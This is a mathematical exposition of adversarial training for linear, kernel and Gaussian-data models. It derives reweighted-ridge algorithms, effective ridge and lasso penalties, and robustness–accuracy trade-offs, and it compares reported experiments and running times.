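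The threshold tends to grow with the number of features. Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fixed the radius and added features to a problem with 100 examples, and the model eventually began to interpolate the training data. A minimum-norm interpolator, even one fitted without any adversary in mind, solves adversarial training at radius $\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$. An attack of radius $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$ on new inputs, in the same norm, raises its root mean squared error by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}\|\beta_{\text{int}}\|_*$, and therefore by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{test}}/\varepsilon_{\text{int}}$ times the mean absolute training target. Adding features therefore often makes interpolators in the matching norm more robust. The guarantee weakens when the norms do not match. For the minimum-$\ell_2$-norm interpolator under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the bound has an extra factor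 of $\sqrt d$, and in earlier work by two of the same researchers, extra features made such models more vulnerable.

The wheat experiment uses a real data set, MAGIC, which holds the genomes and measured traits of 504 wheat lines. Ribeiro and colleagues predicted one continuous trait from between 1,000 and 16,000 randomly chosen positions in the genome, with half of the lines for training and half for testing. At 1,000 features, well-tuned lasso and $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training clearly beat the minimum-$\ell_1$-norm interpolator. With more features, the three became about equally accurate, and the same happened with ridge, $\ell_2$ adversarial training and the minimum-$\ell_2$-norm interpolator. So the choice of radius mattered most when there were only a few times as many features as training examples. With about 60 times as many, even a radius below the threshold did little harm.

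They also tried to set the radius in advance, as the noise theory suggests. The noise $z$ is unknown, so they replaced it by a vector $\xi$ of random normal numbers and used

$$\varepsilon=0.5\,\frac{\|X^\top\xi\|_\infty}{\|\xi\|_1} .$$

The scale of $\xi$ cancels, so the radius can be set without knowing the noise level. Adversarial training with this one radius predicted about as well as the lasso with $\lambda$ chosen by five-fold cross-validation, which fits the model repeatedly on four fifths of the training data and tests it on the rest. The comparison slightly favors the formula, because the theorem has a factor of 3 and 0.5 was chosen empirically after 3 proved too conservative. On a new data set, it would be prudent to try a few values around 0.5.

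Ribeiro and colleagues measured the error on attacked test inputs for a range of training radii and found that the best training radius was not always the test radius. The training radius also helps keep the model from fitting noise. In the worked example, suppose that the true weights are $(1,0)$ and that noise has added 1 to each target, giving $(2,1)$. Training without an adversary returns the noisy fit $(2,1)$, while a radius just above 0.5 recovers the true weights, so adversarial training helps here even if no one attacks the model.

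When the goal is robustness to a known attack, the radius is therefore best treated like any other tuning parameter. For a linear model, this takes little computation. One can train with several radii and compare the average of $(|r_i|+\varepsilon_{\text{test}}\|\beta\|_*)^2$ on held-out examples, which is the exact worst-case error at the test radius.

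## Solving the training problem in linear and kernel models

Tuning the radius requires training several times, so the speed of each run matters. The adversarial loss of a linear model is convex, but its kinks slow down gradient descent, and in 2022 Ribeiro and colleagues still described the optimization as "quite inefficient". An identity for the square of a sum reduces the problem to a short series of ridge regressions and also shows exactly how adversarial training differs from ridge regression.

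### Ridge regression with weights that depend on the data

For positive numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$(a+b)^2=\min_{0<\eta<1}\ \frac{a^2}{\eta}+\frac{b^2}{1-\eta}.$$

The right-hand expression exceeds $(a+b)^2$ by $\big(a(1-\eta)-b\eta\big)^2/\big(\eta(1-\eta)\big)$. This is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\eta=a/(a+b)$.

For an $\ell_2$ adversary, set $a=|r_i|$ and $b=\varepsilon\|\beta\|_2$ for each example. The adversarial training loss becomes

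$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_2\big)^2=\min_{\eta_1,\dots,\eta_n}\ \frac1n\sum_i\frac{r_i^2}{\eta_i}+\Big(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}\sum_i\frac1{1-\eta_i}\Big)\|\beta\|_2^2,\qquad \eta_i=\frac{|r_i|}{|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_2}.$$

The formula on the right gives the minimizing $\eta_i$. With the $\eta_i$ fixed, the expression is a ridge regression in which the squared error of example $i$ has weight $w_i=1/\eta_i$.

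For residuals 3 and 1 with $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_2=1$, the best values are $\eta=(0.75,\,0.5)$. The first example contributes $9/0.75+1/0.25=16$ and the second $1/0.5+1/0.5=4$. The total is 20, the same as $4^2+2^2$. Other values give a larger total. For example, setting both to 0.5 gives 24.

Inserting the best $\eta_i$ gives the weights and the ridge penalty:

$$w_i=1+\frac{\varepsilon\|\beta\|_2}{|r_i|},\qquad \lambda=\varepsilon^2+\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\beta\|_2}\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|r_i| .$$

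Here the weights are 1.33 and 2, with the smaller weight on the example with the larger residual. In least squares, each example pulls on the fit in proportion to its residual, so the pulls would be 3 and 1. The weights change them to 4 and 2. No weight falls below 1, so an outlier keeps at least its full least-squares pull, and the reweighting gives little protection against gross errors in the targets. As a residual approaches zero, its weight grows without limit, which is how training can reach an exact fit at a positive radius.

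The weights differ between examples because each example has its own budget. In robust least squares, the adversary has one budget for the whole data set, so the identity applies once to the whole sum. Every example then gets the same weight, and the result is ordinary ridge regression.

If an adversarial solution $\hat\beta$ is nonzero and all its residuals are nonzero, then $\hat\beta$ minimizes the ridge regression whose sample weights $w$ and penalty $\lambda$ are computed from $\hat\beta$. This holds for any data set, without assumptions about how the data arose. In the earlier example, with inputs $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, targets of 1 and $\varepsilon=1$, no ordinary ridge regression gives the adversarial solution $(4/13,\,3/13)$. The residuals there are $5/13$ and $10/13$, and $\hat\beta$ has norm $5/13$, so $w=(2,\,1.5)$ and $\lambda=2.5$. Ridge regression with these values returns $(4/13,\,3/13)$.

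The reweighting also explains the earlier condition for matching ordinary ridge regression. Compared with equal weights, the weights $w_i$ add a multiple of $\sum_i s_ix_i$ to the gradient of the data-fitting term, where $s_i$ is the sign of residual $i$. When that sum is zero at the solution, the weights have no effect there.

### The algorithm

The right weights depend on the solution, so the algorithm alternates between solving a ridge regression and updating the weights. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, built their regression solver this way:

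1. Set every example weight $w_i$ and every feature's penalty weight $\lambda_j$ to 1.
2. Find the $\beta$ that minimizes $\frac1n\sum_i w_i(y_i-\beta\cdot x_i)^2+\sum_j\lambda_j\beta_j^2$.
3. Compute the residuals and the mean worst-case error $m=\frac1n\sum_i(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*)$.
4. Set $w_i=1+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*/|r_i|$.
5. For an $\ell_2$ adversary, set every $\lambda_j=\varepsilon m/\|\beta\|_2$. For an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, set $\lambda_j=\varepsilon m/|\beta_j|$.
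6. Repeat from step 2 until $\beta$ stops changing.

The $\ell_\infty$ version splits each worst-case error into $d+1$ parts, $|r_i|$ and $\varepsilon|\beta_1|,\dots,\varepsilon|\beta_d|$, and uses the identity for a sum of many terms, which gives each feature its own penalty $\lambda_j$. At the current weights, $\lambda_j\beta_j^2$ equals $\varepsilon m|\beta_j|$, so the ridge step acts like an $\ell_1$ penalty and drives small weights towards zero.

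No pass can raise the adversarial loss. With the $\eta_i$ fixed, the ridge objective is never below the adversarial loss and equals it at the current $\beta$, so any $\beta$ that lowers the ridge objective also lowers the adversarial loss. On the earlier data set with one feature, values −1 and 1, targets 2 and 4, and $\varepsilon=0.1$, successive passes give $\beta$ = 0.500, 0.620, 0.669, 0.685 and 0.691, and the solution is 0.693. Each pass cuts the remaining distance to about a third.

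Steps 4 and 5 divide by residuals and weights that often approach zero. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore replace each absolute value $|a|$ in the identity with $\sqrt{a^2+\tau}$, where $\tau=10^{-20}$. For any positive $\tau$, a general theorem on alternating minimization guarantees convergence. Without $\tau$, a weight that reached zero would stay there, because its penalty would be infinite. The update formulas above follow directly from the identity and differ from their printed ones, which omit some factors of $\varepsilon$.

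Nearly all the computation is in step 2. Solving it directly takes on the order of $d^2n+d^3$ operations, but solving an equivalent system with one unknown per example takes $n^2d+n^3$. For the full wheat data, with 504 examples and 55,067 features, that is about $10^{10}$ operations instead of $10^{14}$. When $n$ and $d$ are both large, Ribeiro and colleagues solve step 2 approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which only requires repeated multiplication by the data matrix. An exact solution is unnecessary because the next pass changes the weights.

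### Running times

Ribeiro and colleagues compared their solver with CVXPY, a Python package that converts convex problems to a standard form and passes them to a general solver. They ran CVXPY with both its default solver and MOSEK, a commercial one. The times are in seconds.

| Features | CVXPY, default solver | CVXPY with MOSEK | Reweighted ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 1.1 |
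| 3,000 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 141.0 | 31.6 | 12.9 |
| 30,000 | 164.6 | 100.3 | 41.9 |

On the full wheat data, their solver converged in less than 5 minutes, while CVXPY had not converged after a day. That failure is hard to predict from the table, where the default solver took only 17% longer with 30,000 features than with 10,000. The default solver may have stopped at 30,000 features before reaching an accurate solution, so the comparison with MOSEK is more reliable. In that comparison, their solver was two to five times faster with 1,000 or more features.

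Gradient descent on the closed-form loss converges much more slowly. In one test it was $10^{-6}$ above the minimum after 10,000 iterations, while the conjugate gradient version came within $10^{-10}$ in 100. Stefansson and colleagues extended the reweighting to the Wasserstein family by also recomputing each example's budget in every pass, and found it faster than a saddle-point solver at larger sample sizes.

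Ribeiro and colleagues also compared $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training at a preset radius with a cross-validated lasso on seven data sets besides the wheat data. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a model explains. On unmodified test inputs, adversarial training matched the lasso or trailed it by up to 0.05. When they attacked the test inputs with a radius of 0.2, adversarial training had the higher $R^2$ on all seven, by 0.55 on the Abalone data (predicting a shellfish's age from its measurements) but by only 0.03 on diamond prices.

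The identity does not fit the logistic loss, which is not a square. For classification Ribeiro and colleagues add a single variable $t$ and solve

$$\min_{\beta,\,t}\ \frac1n\sum_i\log\big(1+e^{-y_i(\beta\cdot x_i)+t}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad t\ge\varepsilon\|\beta\|_* .$$

The loss increases with $t$, so the solution has $t=\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$ and the new problem is equivalent to the original. The loss is now smooth because the kinks of the norm are in the constraint. Each step takes a gradient step in $(\beta,t)$ and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. For an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, this second part shrinks every weight by the same amount and sets the smallest to zero, as the lasso does. After $k$ steps, the gap to the minimum is at most of order $1/k$, or $1/k^2$ with momentum, compared with $1/\sqrt k$ for gradient descent on the original loss. The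 method handles only two classes.

### Kernel models with an adversary that changes the features

For an $\ell_2$ adversary, the smaller system in step 2 depends on the inputs only through their inner products $x_i\cdot x_j$. Kernel methods replace these with a function $k(x,x')$ that equals the inner product of $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$, where $\phi(x)$ is a possibly infinite list of features computed from $x$. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\kappa\|x-x'\|_2^2)$. The model $f$ is linear in the features but can be nonlinear in $x$. Its norm $\|f\|$ is the length of its weight vector in feature space, and kernel ridge regression adds $\lambda\|f\|^2$ to the mean squared error.

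Because $f$ is nonlinear, the worst change to an input has no closed formula. Training is still convex in $f$, since it minimizes a maximum of convex functions, but each evaluation of the loss requires a search that can stop at a local maximum. In their 2025 paper on kernel learning, Ribeiro and colleagues instead let the adversary add a vector of norm at most $\varepsilon$ to $\phi(x)$. With this change, the dual-norm argument applies as before, and the worst-case squared error is $(|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\|f\|)^2$. The same algorithm solves the problem with a series of weighted kernel ridge regressions, each taking on the order of $n^3$ operations.

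**What the feature radius means for inputs.** Changing $x$ to $x'$ moves the features by a distance whose square is $k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x')$. For the Gaussian kernel, this distance stays within $\varepsilon$ as long as

$$\|x'-x\|_2\le\sqrt{\frac1\kappa\log\frac{2}{2-\varepsilon^2}} .$$

The worst feature change within the training radius raises the loss at least as much as any input change that radius covers, so the training loss is an upper bound on the loss under such an input attack. With $\kappa=1$, a feature radius of 0.1 covers input changes of size up to 0.071. Ribeiro and colleagues print $\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon^2$, which would give 0.23 and overstate the size covered about threefold.

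The bound can be loose because most feature changes correspond to no input. Where $f$ is flat, a small change to the input barely alters the prediction, but the feature adversary still shifts it by $\varepsilon\|f\|$. The bound is also useful only for radii below 1. Every $\phi(x)$ has length 1 under the Gaussian kernel, so an adversary with radius 1 can move it to zero, and training returns $f=0$. At that radius the formula covers input changes up to $0.83/\sqrt\kappa$, so protecting against larger changes requires a smaller $\kappa$, which makes the model smoother.

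**Adapting to noise.** The algorithm's final ridge penalty is $\varepsilon^2$ plus $\varepsilon$ times the mean absolute residual divided by $\|f\|$, so it rises with the noise and falls with the size of the function. The best $\lambda$ in the error bound of Ribeiro and colleagues for kernel ridge regression does the same. If the targets are $f_0(x_i)$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, this $\lambda$ is proportional to $\sigma/(\|f_0\|\sqrt n)$ and gives a bound of order $\sigma\|f_0\|/\sqrt n$. Their bound for adversarial training has the same order with a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, which can be chosen without knowing $\sigma$ or $\|f_0\|$. If $\lambda$ is also chosen without knowing them, the bound for kernel ridge regression is of order $(\sigma^2+\|f_0\|^2)/\sqrt n$, which is about ten times as large when $\sigma$ is a tenth of $\|f_0\|$, ignoring constants.

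The evidence that adversarial training with the default radius adapts to the target's smoothness is mostly experimental, because the faster rates that Ribeiro and colleagues prove for smooth kernels need a smaller radius. They fitted a sine wave and a square wave and measured how fast the test error fell with $n$, using cross-validated kernel ridge regression for comparison. On the sine wave, the error fell roughly as $1/n$ for both methods with all four kernels they tried. On the square wave, adversarial training came close to ridge regression only with the roughest kernel, where the error fell as $n^{-0.67}$, against $n^{-0.73}$ for ridge. With a smoother kernel, Matérn-5/2, the rates were $n^{-0.37}$ and $n^{-0.63}$. So the default radius adapts well to smooth targets but only partly to rough ones.

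Ribeiro and colleagues also compared training methods on five regression data sets, attacking each test input with a change of up to 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$ norm. Each cell gives $R^2$ without and with the attack.

| Data | Feature adversary, default radius | Feature adversary, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Input adversary ($\ell_\infty$) | Kernel ridge, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.57 / 0.13 | 0.38 / 0.30 | 0.57 / −0.11 | 0.57 / −0.16 |
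| Diabetes | 0.38 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.17 | 0.37 / 0.16 | 0.38 / 0.15 |
| Pollution | 0.70 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.58 | 0.68 / 0.49 | 0.68 / 0.49 |
| US crime | 0.65 / 0.44 | 0.45 / 0.36 | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.65 / 0.21 |
| Wine | 0.39 / 0.06 | 0.16 / 0.11 | 0.38 / −0.15 | 0.38 / −0.17 |

At the default radius, the feature adversary improved robustness on all five data sets without reducing ordinary accuracy. The larger radius helped further on Abalone and Wine, but it lowered the ordinary $R^2$ by a third or more on those two data sets. Surprisingly, training against input changes did badly under an input attack. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature version is easier to optimize, which is plausible, since the input version ended up almost identical to plain ridge. The table is therefore good evidence that the feature adversary beats ridge, but weaker evidence that it would beat input-space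 training done well.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, let the adversary perturb the inputs and approximate the training problem for classification losses with bounded slope. Their approximation is convex only when there are two classes. They found that kernel classifiers are fairly robust even without adversarial training. In tasks with many classes, these classifiers kept up to 40 percentage points more accuracy under attack than ordinarily trained neural networks. On 388 test images of clothing that every model classified correctly, they measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that fooled each model. The kernel model trained with their approximation was harder to fool than all the others, including neural networks trained against the same adversary.

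## Gaussian data with unequal variances

On a finite training set, $\ell_2$ adversarial training and ridge regression share a solution only under special conditions. If the data are Gaussian and the loss is averaged over the whole distribution instead of a sample, they always share one, and a formula gives the matching $\lambda$. The formula implies that adversarial training removes weight mainly from the directions in which the inputs vary least, even when those directions help to predict the target.

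### Why the match becomes exact

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which has the variances of the features on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The targets are $y=\theta\cdot x+z$, with true weights $\theta$ and independent Gaussian noise $z$ of variance $\sigma^2$. A model with weights $\beta$ then has the residual $r=(\theta-\beta)\cdot x+z$. This is a sum of Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too, with mean zero. Its variance is the ordinary risk, the expected squared error on a new example:

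$$R=(\beta-\theta)^\top\Sigma(\beta-\theta)+\sigma^2 .$$

(Here $R$ is a mean square, whereas earlier the letter stood for a root mean square.) The adversarial risk is the expected value of the worst-case squared error, $(|r|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*)^2$. The mean absolute value of a Gaussian variable with mean zero is always $c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ times its standard deviation, so the adversarial risk equals

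$$R+2\varepsilon c\sqrt R\,\|\beta\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2 .$$

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives this formula for $\ell_2$ changes to independent features of equal variance. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) derives it for any covariance matrix, but only for noiseless targets. Sabelli extended that result to noisy targets.

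On a training set, the cross term depends on the mean absolute residual, which can change while the mean squared residual stays the same. For Gaussian data, the cross term depends only on $R$ and the norm of the weights, and the adversarial risk increases with both. Let $\beta$ be the minimizer of the adversarial risk and $t$ its norm. No other weights with norm at most $t$ can have a lower $R$, because they would then have a lower adversarial risk. So $\beta$ minimizes the ordinary risk subject to a limit on the norm. This is the constrained form of ridge regression for $\ell_2$ changes and of the lasso for $\ell_\infty$ changes, with the squared error averaged over the whole distribution.

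### The effective ridge penalty

For $\ell_2$ changes, let $q=\|\beta\|_2/\sqrt R$, the ratio of the size of the weights to the typical prediction error. Setting half the gradient of the adversarial risk to zero gives

$$(1+\varepsilon cq)\,\Sigma(\beta-\theta)+\varepsilon\Big(\frac cq+\varepsilon\Big)\beta=0 .$$

Dividing by the first bracket turns this into the equation for ridge regression, $\Sigma(\beta-\theta)+\lambda\beta=0$, with

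$$\lambda=\frac{\varepsilon\,(c/q+\varepsilon)}{1+\varepsilon cq},\qquad \beta=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\theta .$$

The numerator is the ridge penalty from the reweighting algorithm for finite data, where the mean absolute residual is $c\sqrt R$. The denominator is the average effect of that algorithm's example weights, an effect that is the same in every direction on Gaussian data.

If the features are uncorrelated, ridge regression multiplies the weight of a feature with variance $s$ by $s/(s+\lambda)$. Features with variance well above $\lambda$ keep nearly all their weight, and features with variance well below it lose nearly all.

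Since $q$ depends on the solution, the equation for $\lambda$ must be solved iteratively. As an example, we use two uncorrelated features with variances 1 and 0.01, true weights $(1,1)$, noise variance 0.25 and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

1. At the true weights, $R=0.25$ and $q=2.83$, so $\lambda=0.0312$.
2. Ridge regression with this $\lambda$ gives the weights $(0.970,\,0.243)$. Now $q=1.97$ and $\lambda=0.0436$.
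3. The next two rounds give $\lambda=0.0447$ and $\lambda=0.0448$, and the weights settle at $(0.957,\,0.183)$.

The second feature loses 82% of its weight, although its true weight is as large as the first one's. This happens because the radius of 0.1 is a tenth of the first feature's standard deviation but a full standard deviation of the second's. A unit of weight on either feature helps the adversary equally, but the second feature contributes little to prediction, since leaving it out raises the ordinary risk by only 0.01. Moving from the true weights to the adversarial solution raises the ordinary risk from 0.250 to 0.259 and lowers the adversarial risk from 0.383 to 0.347.

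An $\ell_\infty$ adversary with the same radius goes further. The same calculation gives the matching lasso penalty,

$$\lambda=\frac{2\varepsilon\big(c\sqrt R+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_1\big)}{1+\varepsilon c\,\|\beta\|_1/\sqrt R},$$

which is about 0.088 here. The lasso sets an uncorrelated feature's weight to zero if twice its variance times its true weight is below $\lambda$. For the second feature this number is 0.02, so the solution is $(0.956,\,0)$.

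### How noise changes the effect of a small radius

The noise in the targets has a strong influence on $\lambda$. With the same two features and the same $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1, different noise levels give:

| Noise variance | $\lambda$ | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 0.25 | 0.045 | (0.957, 0.183) |
| 1 | 0.091 | (0.917, 0.099) |

Doubling the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to 1 roughly doubles $\lambda$. Without noise, adversarial training does not change the weights at all. Xing and colleagues prove that for noiseless targets this holds up to the radius

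$$\varepsilon_1=\frac{c\,\|\theta\|_2}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\theta}},$$

which is 0.112 in the example. As with the interpolation threshold on finite data, a kink causes this, here the kink of $\sqrt R$ at $R=0$. The low-variance feature makes $\varepsilon_1$ small, because a departure along it adds little to $\sqrt R$. If every variance is 1, $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.80.

Xing and colleagues remark that the risk has similar properties when the targets contain Gaussian noise. This is only partly right. Noise keeps $R$ above zero, which removes the kink, and then every positive radius shrinks the weights. What does carry over is the upper threshold, from which the best weights are zero:

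$$\varepsilon_{\text{zero}}=\frac{\|\Sigma\theta\|_2}{c\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta+\sigma^2}} .$$

This is the limit of the finite-sample formula $\|X^\top y\|_2/\sum_i|y_i|$. In the example, it is 1.25 without noise and 1.12 with a noise variance of 0.25.

Between the thresholds, when the variances are equal, the solution is $\theta$ scaled down. Without noise, $\lambda=(\varepsilon^2-c\varepsilon)/(1-c\varepsilon)$. This equals 1 at $\varepsilon=1$, which halves every weight.

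The robust weights depend only on $\theta$, $\Sigma$, $\sigma^2$ and $\varepsilon$, so one can compute them without adversarial training. Xing and colleagues propose first estimating $\theta$ and $\Sigma$ by standard methods, such as least squares and the sample covariance, and then putting the estimates into the ridge formula. With those estimates, the adversarial risk approaches its lowest possible value if $d\log n/n$ goes to zero. If few of the true weights are nonzero and $\Sigma$ has a suitable structure, using the lasso in the first step requires less data.

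Robust weights are harder to estimate than ordinary ones. Without noise, least squares recovers $\theta$ exactly from $d$ examples, but the robust weights also depend on $\Sigma$, and any estimate of them has a worst-case squared error of at least order $d/n$. Inputs without targets can therefore help by improving the estimate of $\Sigma$. The robust weights can also be dense when $\theta$ is sparse. For example, if two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, with $\theta=(1,0)$ and $\lambda=1$, the robust weights are $(0.47,\,0.13)$. The irrelevant feature gains weight because it is correlated with the relevant one, and spreading weight over both features shortens the weight vector.

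### A robust classifier with a changed covariance

Adversarial training has a similar effect on a Gaussian model for classification. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) studies two equally likely classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, whose inputs are Gaussian with mean $y\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$. Maximum likelihood chooses the mean and covariance that make the observed data most probable. The resulting classifier predicts the sign of $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so its weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. In the robust version, an $\ell_2$ adversary first moves each input to the point within the radius that is least probable under the model.

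Their theorem states that there is some $\varepsilon_0>0$ such that, for every radius below $\varepsilon_0$, robust training still learns the true mean $\mu$, but it learns the covariance

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+mI+\sqrt{m\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}.$$

The number $m$ (written $1/\lambda$ in the paper) is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$. The proof covers a slightly relaxed version of the problem, which approaches the original exponentially fast as the number of features grows.

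Each variance $s$ in $\Sigma$ becomes a number between $s+m$ and $s+2m$ in $\Sigma_r$. With $m=0.01$, a variance of 1 becomes 1.02, and a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.026. The classifier loses 2% of its weight in the first direction and 62% in the second. Ridge regression works in nearly the same way. Least squares has the weights $\Sigma^{-1}b$, where $b=\Sigma\theta$ contains the covariances between the features and the target. Ridge regression keeps $b$ but replaces $\Sigma$ by $\Sigma+\lambda I$. With either adversarial training or ridge regression, the model behaves as if the inputs had extra variance of similar size in every direction.

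The theorem is a weaker guide to choosing a penalty than the regression result. It holds only for small radii and gives $m$ only up to constant factors. Its loss measures how probable the inputs are under the model rather than how often the classifier is wrong.

A second theorem by Ilyas and colleagues traces the vulnerability of the ordinary classifier to the unequal variances themselves. Here the adversary has no fixed radius, but pays a price $C$ per unit of squared change, with $C$ larger than one over the smallest variance. The expected rise in the loss is then proportional to

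$$\sum_j\left[\Big(\frac{Cs_j}{Cs_j-1}\Big)^2-1\right],$$

where the $s_j$ are the variances in the uncorrelated directions. (The paper prints the price without the square, but then the loss would have no upper limit.) For a fixed total variance the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal. With $C=200$, variances of 1 and 0.01 give 3.01, while two variances of 0.505 give 0.04. Nearly all of the 3.01 comes from the low-variance direction.

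Ilyas and colleagues call such a direction a non-robust feature. It helps tell the classes apart, but a small change to the input can reverse what it indicates. They conclude that robust training works like a prior (an assumption made before seeing the data) against relying on directions in which small $\ell_2$ changes have a large effect.

### The trade-off between ordinary and adversarial risk

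Like adversarial risk alone, a weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial risk increases with $R$ and with $\|\beta\|_2$, so a ridge solution minimizes it too. With unlimited Gaussian data, ridge regression with varying $\lambda$ therefore produces every optimal tradeoff between the two risks, at every test radius.

In the two-feature example, the optimal trade-offs run from the true weights, with ordinary risk 0.250 and adversarial risk 0.383, to the adversarial solution, with 0.259 and 0.347. Raising $\lambda$ beyond that point increases both risks. A model with ordinary risk above 0.259 can therefore be changed to reduce both. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) establishes thresholds above which accuracy and robustness need not conflict for general attack norms.

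Javanmard and colleagues worked out the full tradeoff curve between ordinary and adversarial risk for features with variance 1, where all the optimal weights are multiples of $\theta$. In the case they plot, the noise variance equals the variance of $\theta\cdot x$ and the test radius is 0.5. Solving the fixed-point equations gives the lowest adversarial risk at weights of about $0.52\,\theta$. Compared with the true weights, these cut adversarial risk by 14% and raise ordinary risk by 23%. The attack is about 1/60 of the typical length of an input with 1,000 features, but its effect is large because it moves the input entirely along the direction of the weights, where the inputs have a standard deviation of only 1.

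The trade-off can disappear in classification. If two Gaussian classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same variance in every direction, weights along $\mu$ give the lowest error both with and without an $\ell_2$ attack. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the trade-off vanishes for $\ell_2$ changes when the adversary shifts the distribution of the data instead of each example separately. The trade-off remains in regression with noisy targets, where an adversary with a 2-Wasserstein budget of $\varepsilon$ on the inputs raises the risk to $(\sqrt R+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_2)^2$. Shrinking the weights slightly from $\theta$ lowers this risk, because the norm falls in proportion to the change while $R$ rises only with its square.

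### When the number of examples grows with the number of features

The results so far assume unlimited data. Javanmard and colleagues also let the number of examples $n$ and the number of features $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio $n/d$, again for independent features of equal variance. They prove that both risks of the adversarially trained weights then converge to fixed values, which can be found by optimizing over five numbers. The proof mainly uses a theorem that allows the random input matrix in the training problem to be replaced by two random vectors without changing the limits. Simulations with 1,000 features closely matched the predicted values.

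As $n/d$ grows, adversarial training eventually reaches every point on the optimal trade-off curve, each with a different training radius. Training at the test radius gives the point with the lowest adversarial risk, and smaller radii give the other points. With less data, the curve for adversarial training lies above the optimal one.

The effect of adversarial training on ordinary risk depends on the amount of data. With fewer examples than features, the risk falls as the radius increases from zero to moderate values. With ten examples per feature, the risk hardly changes at first and then rises quickly. Least squares fits much of the noise when data are scarce, and shrinking the weights corrects this. When data are plentiful, least squares fits little of the noise, so shrinkage mostly adds bias.

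The ordinary risk of least squares peaks when the number of features equals the number of examples and then falls, a pattern known as double descent. Javanmard and colleagues find the same pattern under adversarial training, but the peak moves to more features per example as the radius grows. This is consistent with the finding by Ribeiro and colleagues that the interpolation threshold tends to rise with the number of features, so a larger radius requires more features before training fits every example exactly.

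### The effective penalty during training

Sabelli's analysis of stochastic gradient descent allows unequal variances and follows the weights during training. With many features, a step of $\ell_2$ adversarial training is on average a step of ridge regression with

$$\text{learning rate}\ \ \gamma\,(1+\varepsilon cq)\qquad\text{and penalty}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\varepsilon(c/q+\varepsilon)}{1+\varepsilon cq},$$

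where $\gamma$ is the learning rate that the user sets and $q$ comes from the current weights. The penalty is strong while the error is large compared with the weights, and it fades as the fit improves. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is 0.80 at $q=0.1$ and 0.01 at $q=10$. The learning rate changes less, from 1.01 times $\gamma$ to 1.80 times. Stochastic gradient descent on ridge regression with the same changing learning rate and penalty followed almost the same path in simulations.

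With a constant learning rate, the weights approach a ridge solution whose $\lambda$ differs slightly from that of the minimizer of the adversarial risk. The difference arises because the random choice of examples keeps disturbing the weights, which changes $q$ and therefore $\lambda$. It shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ does. Sabelli's proof assumes that $q$ settles down during training. Simulations support the assumption, but there is no general proof of it.

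The penalty also makes the weights learn at more similar speeds. In least squares, the weight of an uncorrelated feature approaches its final value at a rate proportional to the feature's variance, so with variances of 1 and 0.01 one weight learns 100 times as fast as the other. Adding $\lambda=0.0448$ to both variances reduces this ratio to 19. This helps explain Sabelli's comparison of two idealized rules for choosing the learning rate. One lowers the adversarial risk as much as possible at the next step, and the other brings the weights as close as possible to the solution. With very unequal variances, the first can take much smaller steps than the second, and the difference shrinks as the radius grows. Both rules require knowing the data distribution, so they are benchmarks rather than practical methods.

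### When the residuals are not Gaussian

For any data with zero-mean residuals, the adversarial risk is

$$R+2\varepsilon\kappa\sqrt R\,\|\beta\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2 ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the mean absolute residual divided by the root mean square residual. It is 0.80 for a Gaussian residual, 0.87 for a uniform one and 0.71 for one with a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails.

If $\kappa$ does not depend on the weights, everything above still holds with $\kappa$ in place of $c$. This happens, for example, when a common random factor multiplies Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise, which produces heavy tails. $\kappa$ is also nearly constant whenever noise makes up most of the residual. In the two-feature example, noise accounts for 97% of the ordinary risk at the solution. If that noise had a Laplace distribution, $\lambda$ would be about 0.041 instead of 0.045, and the weights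 would be about $(0.961,\,0.196)$.

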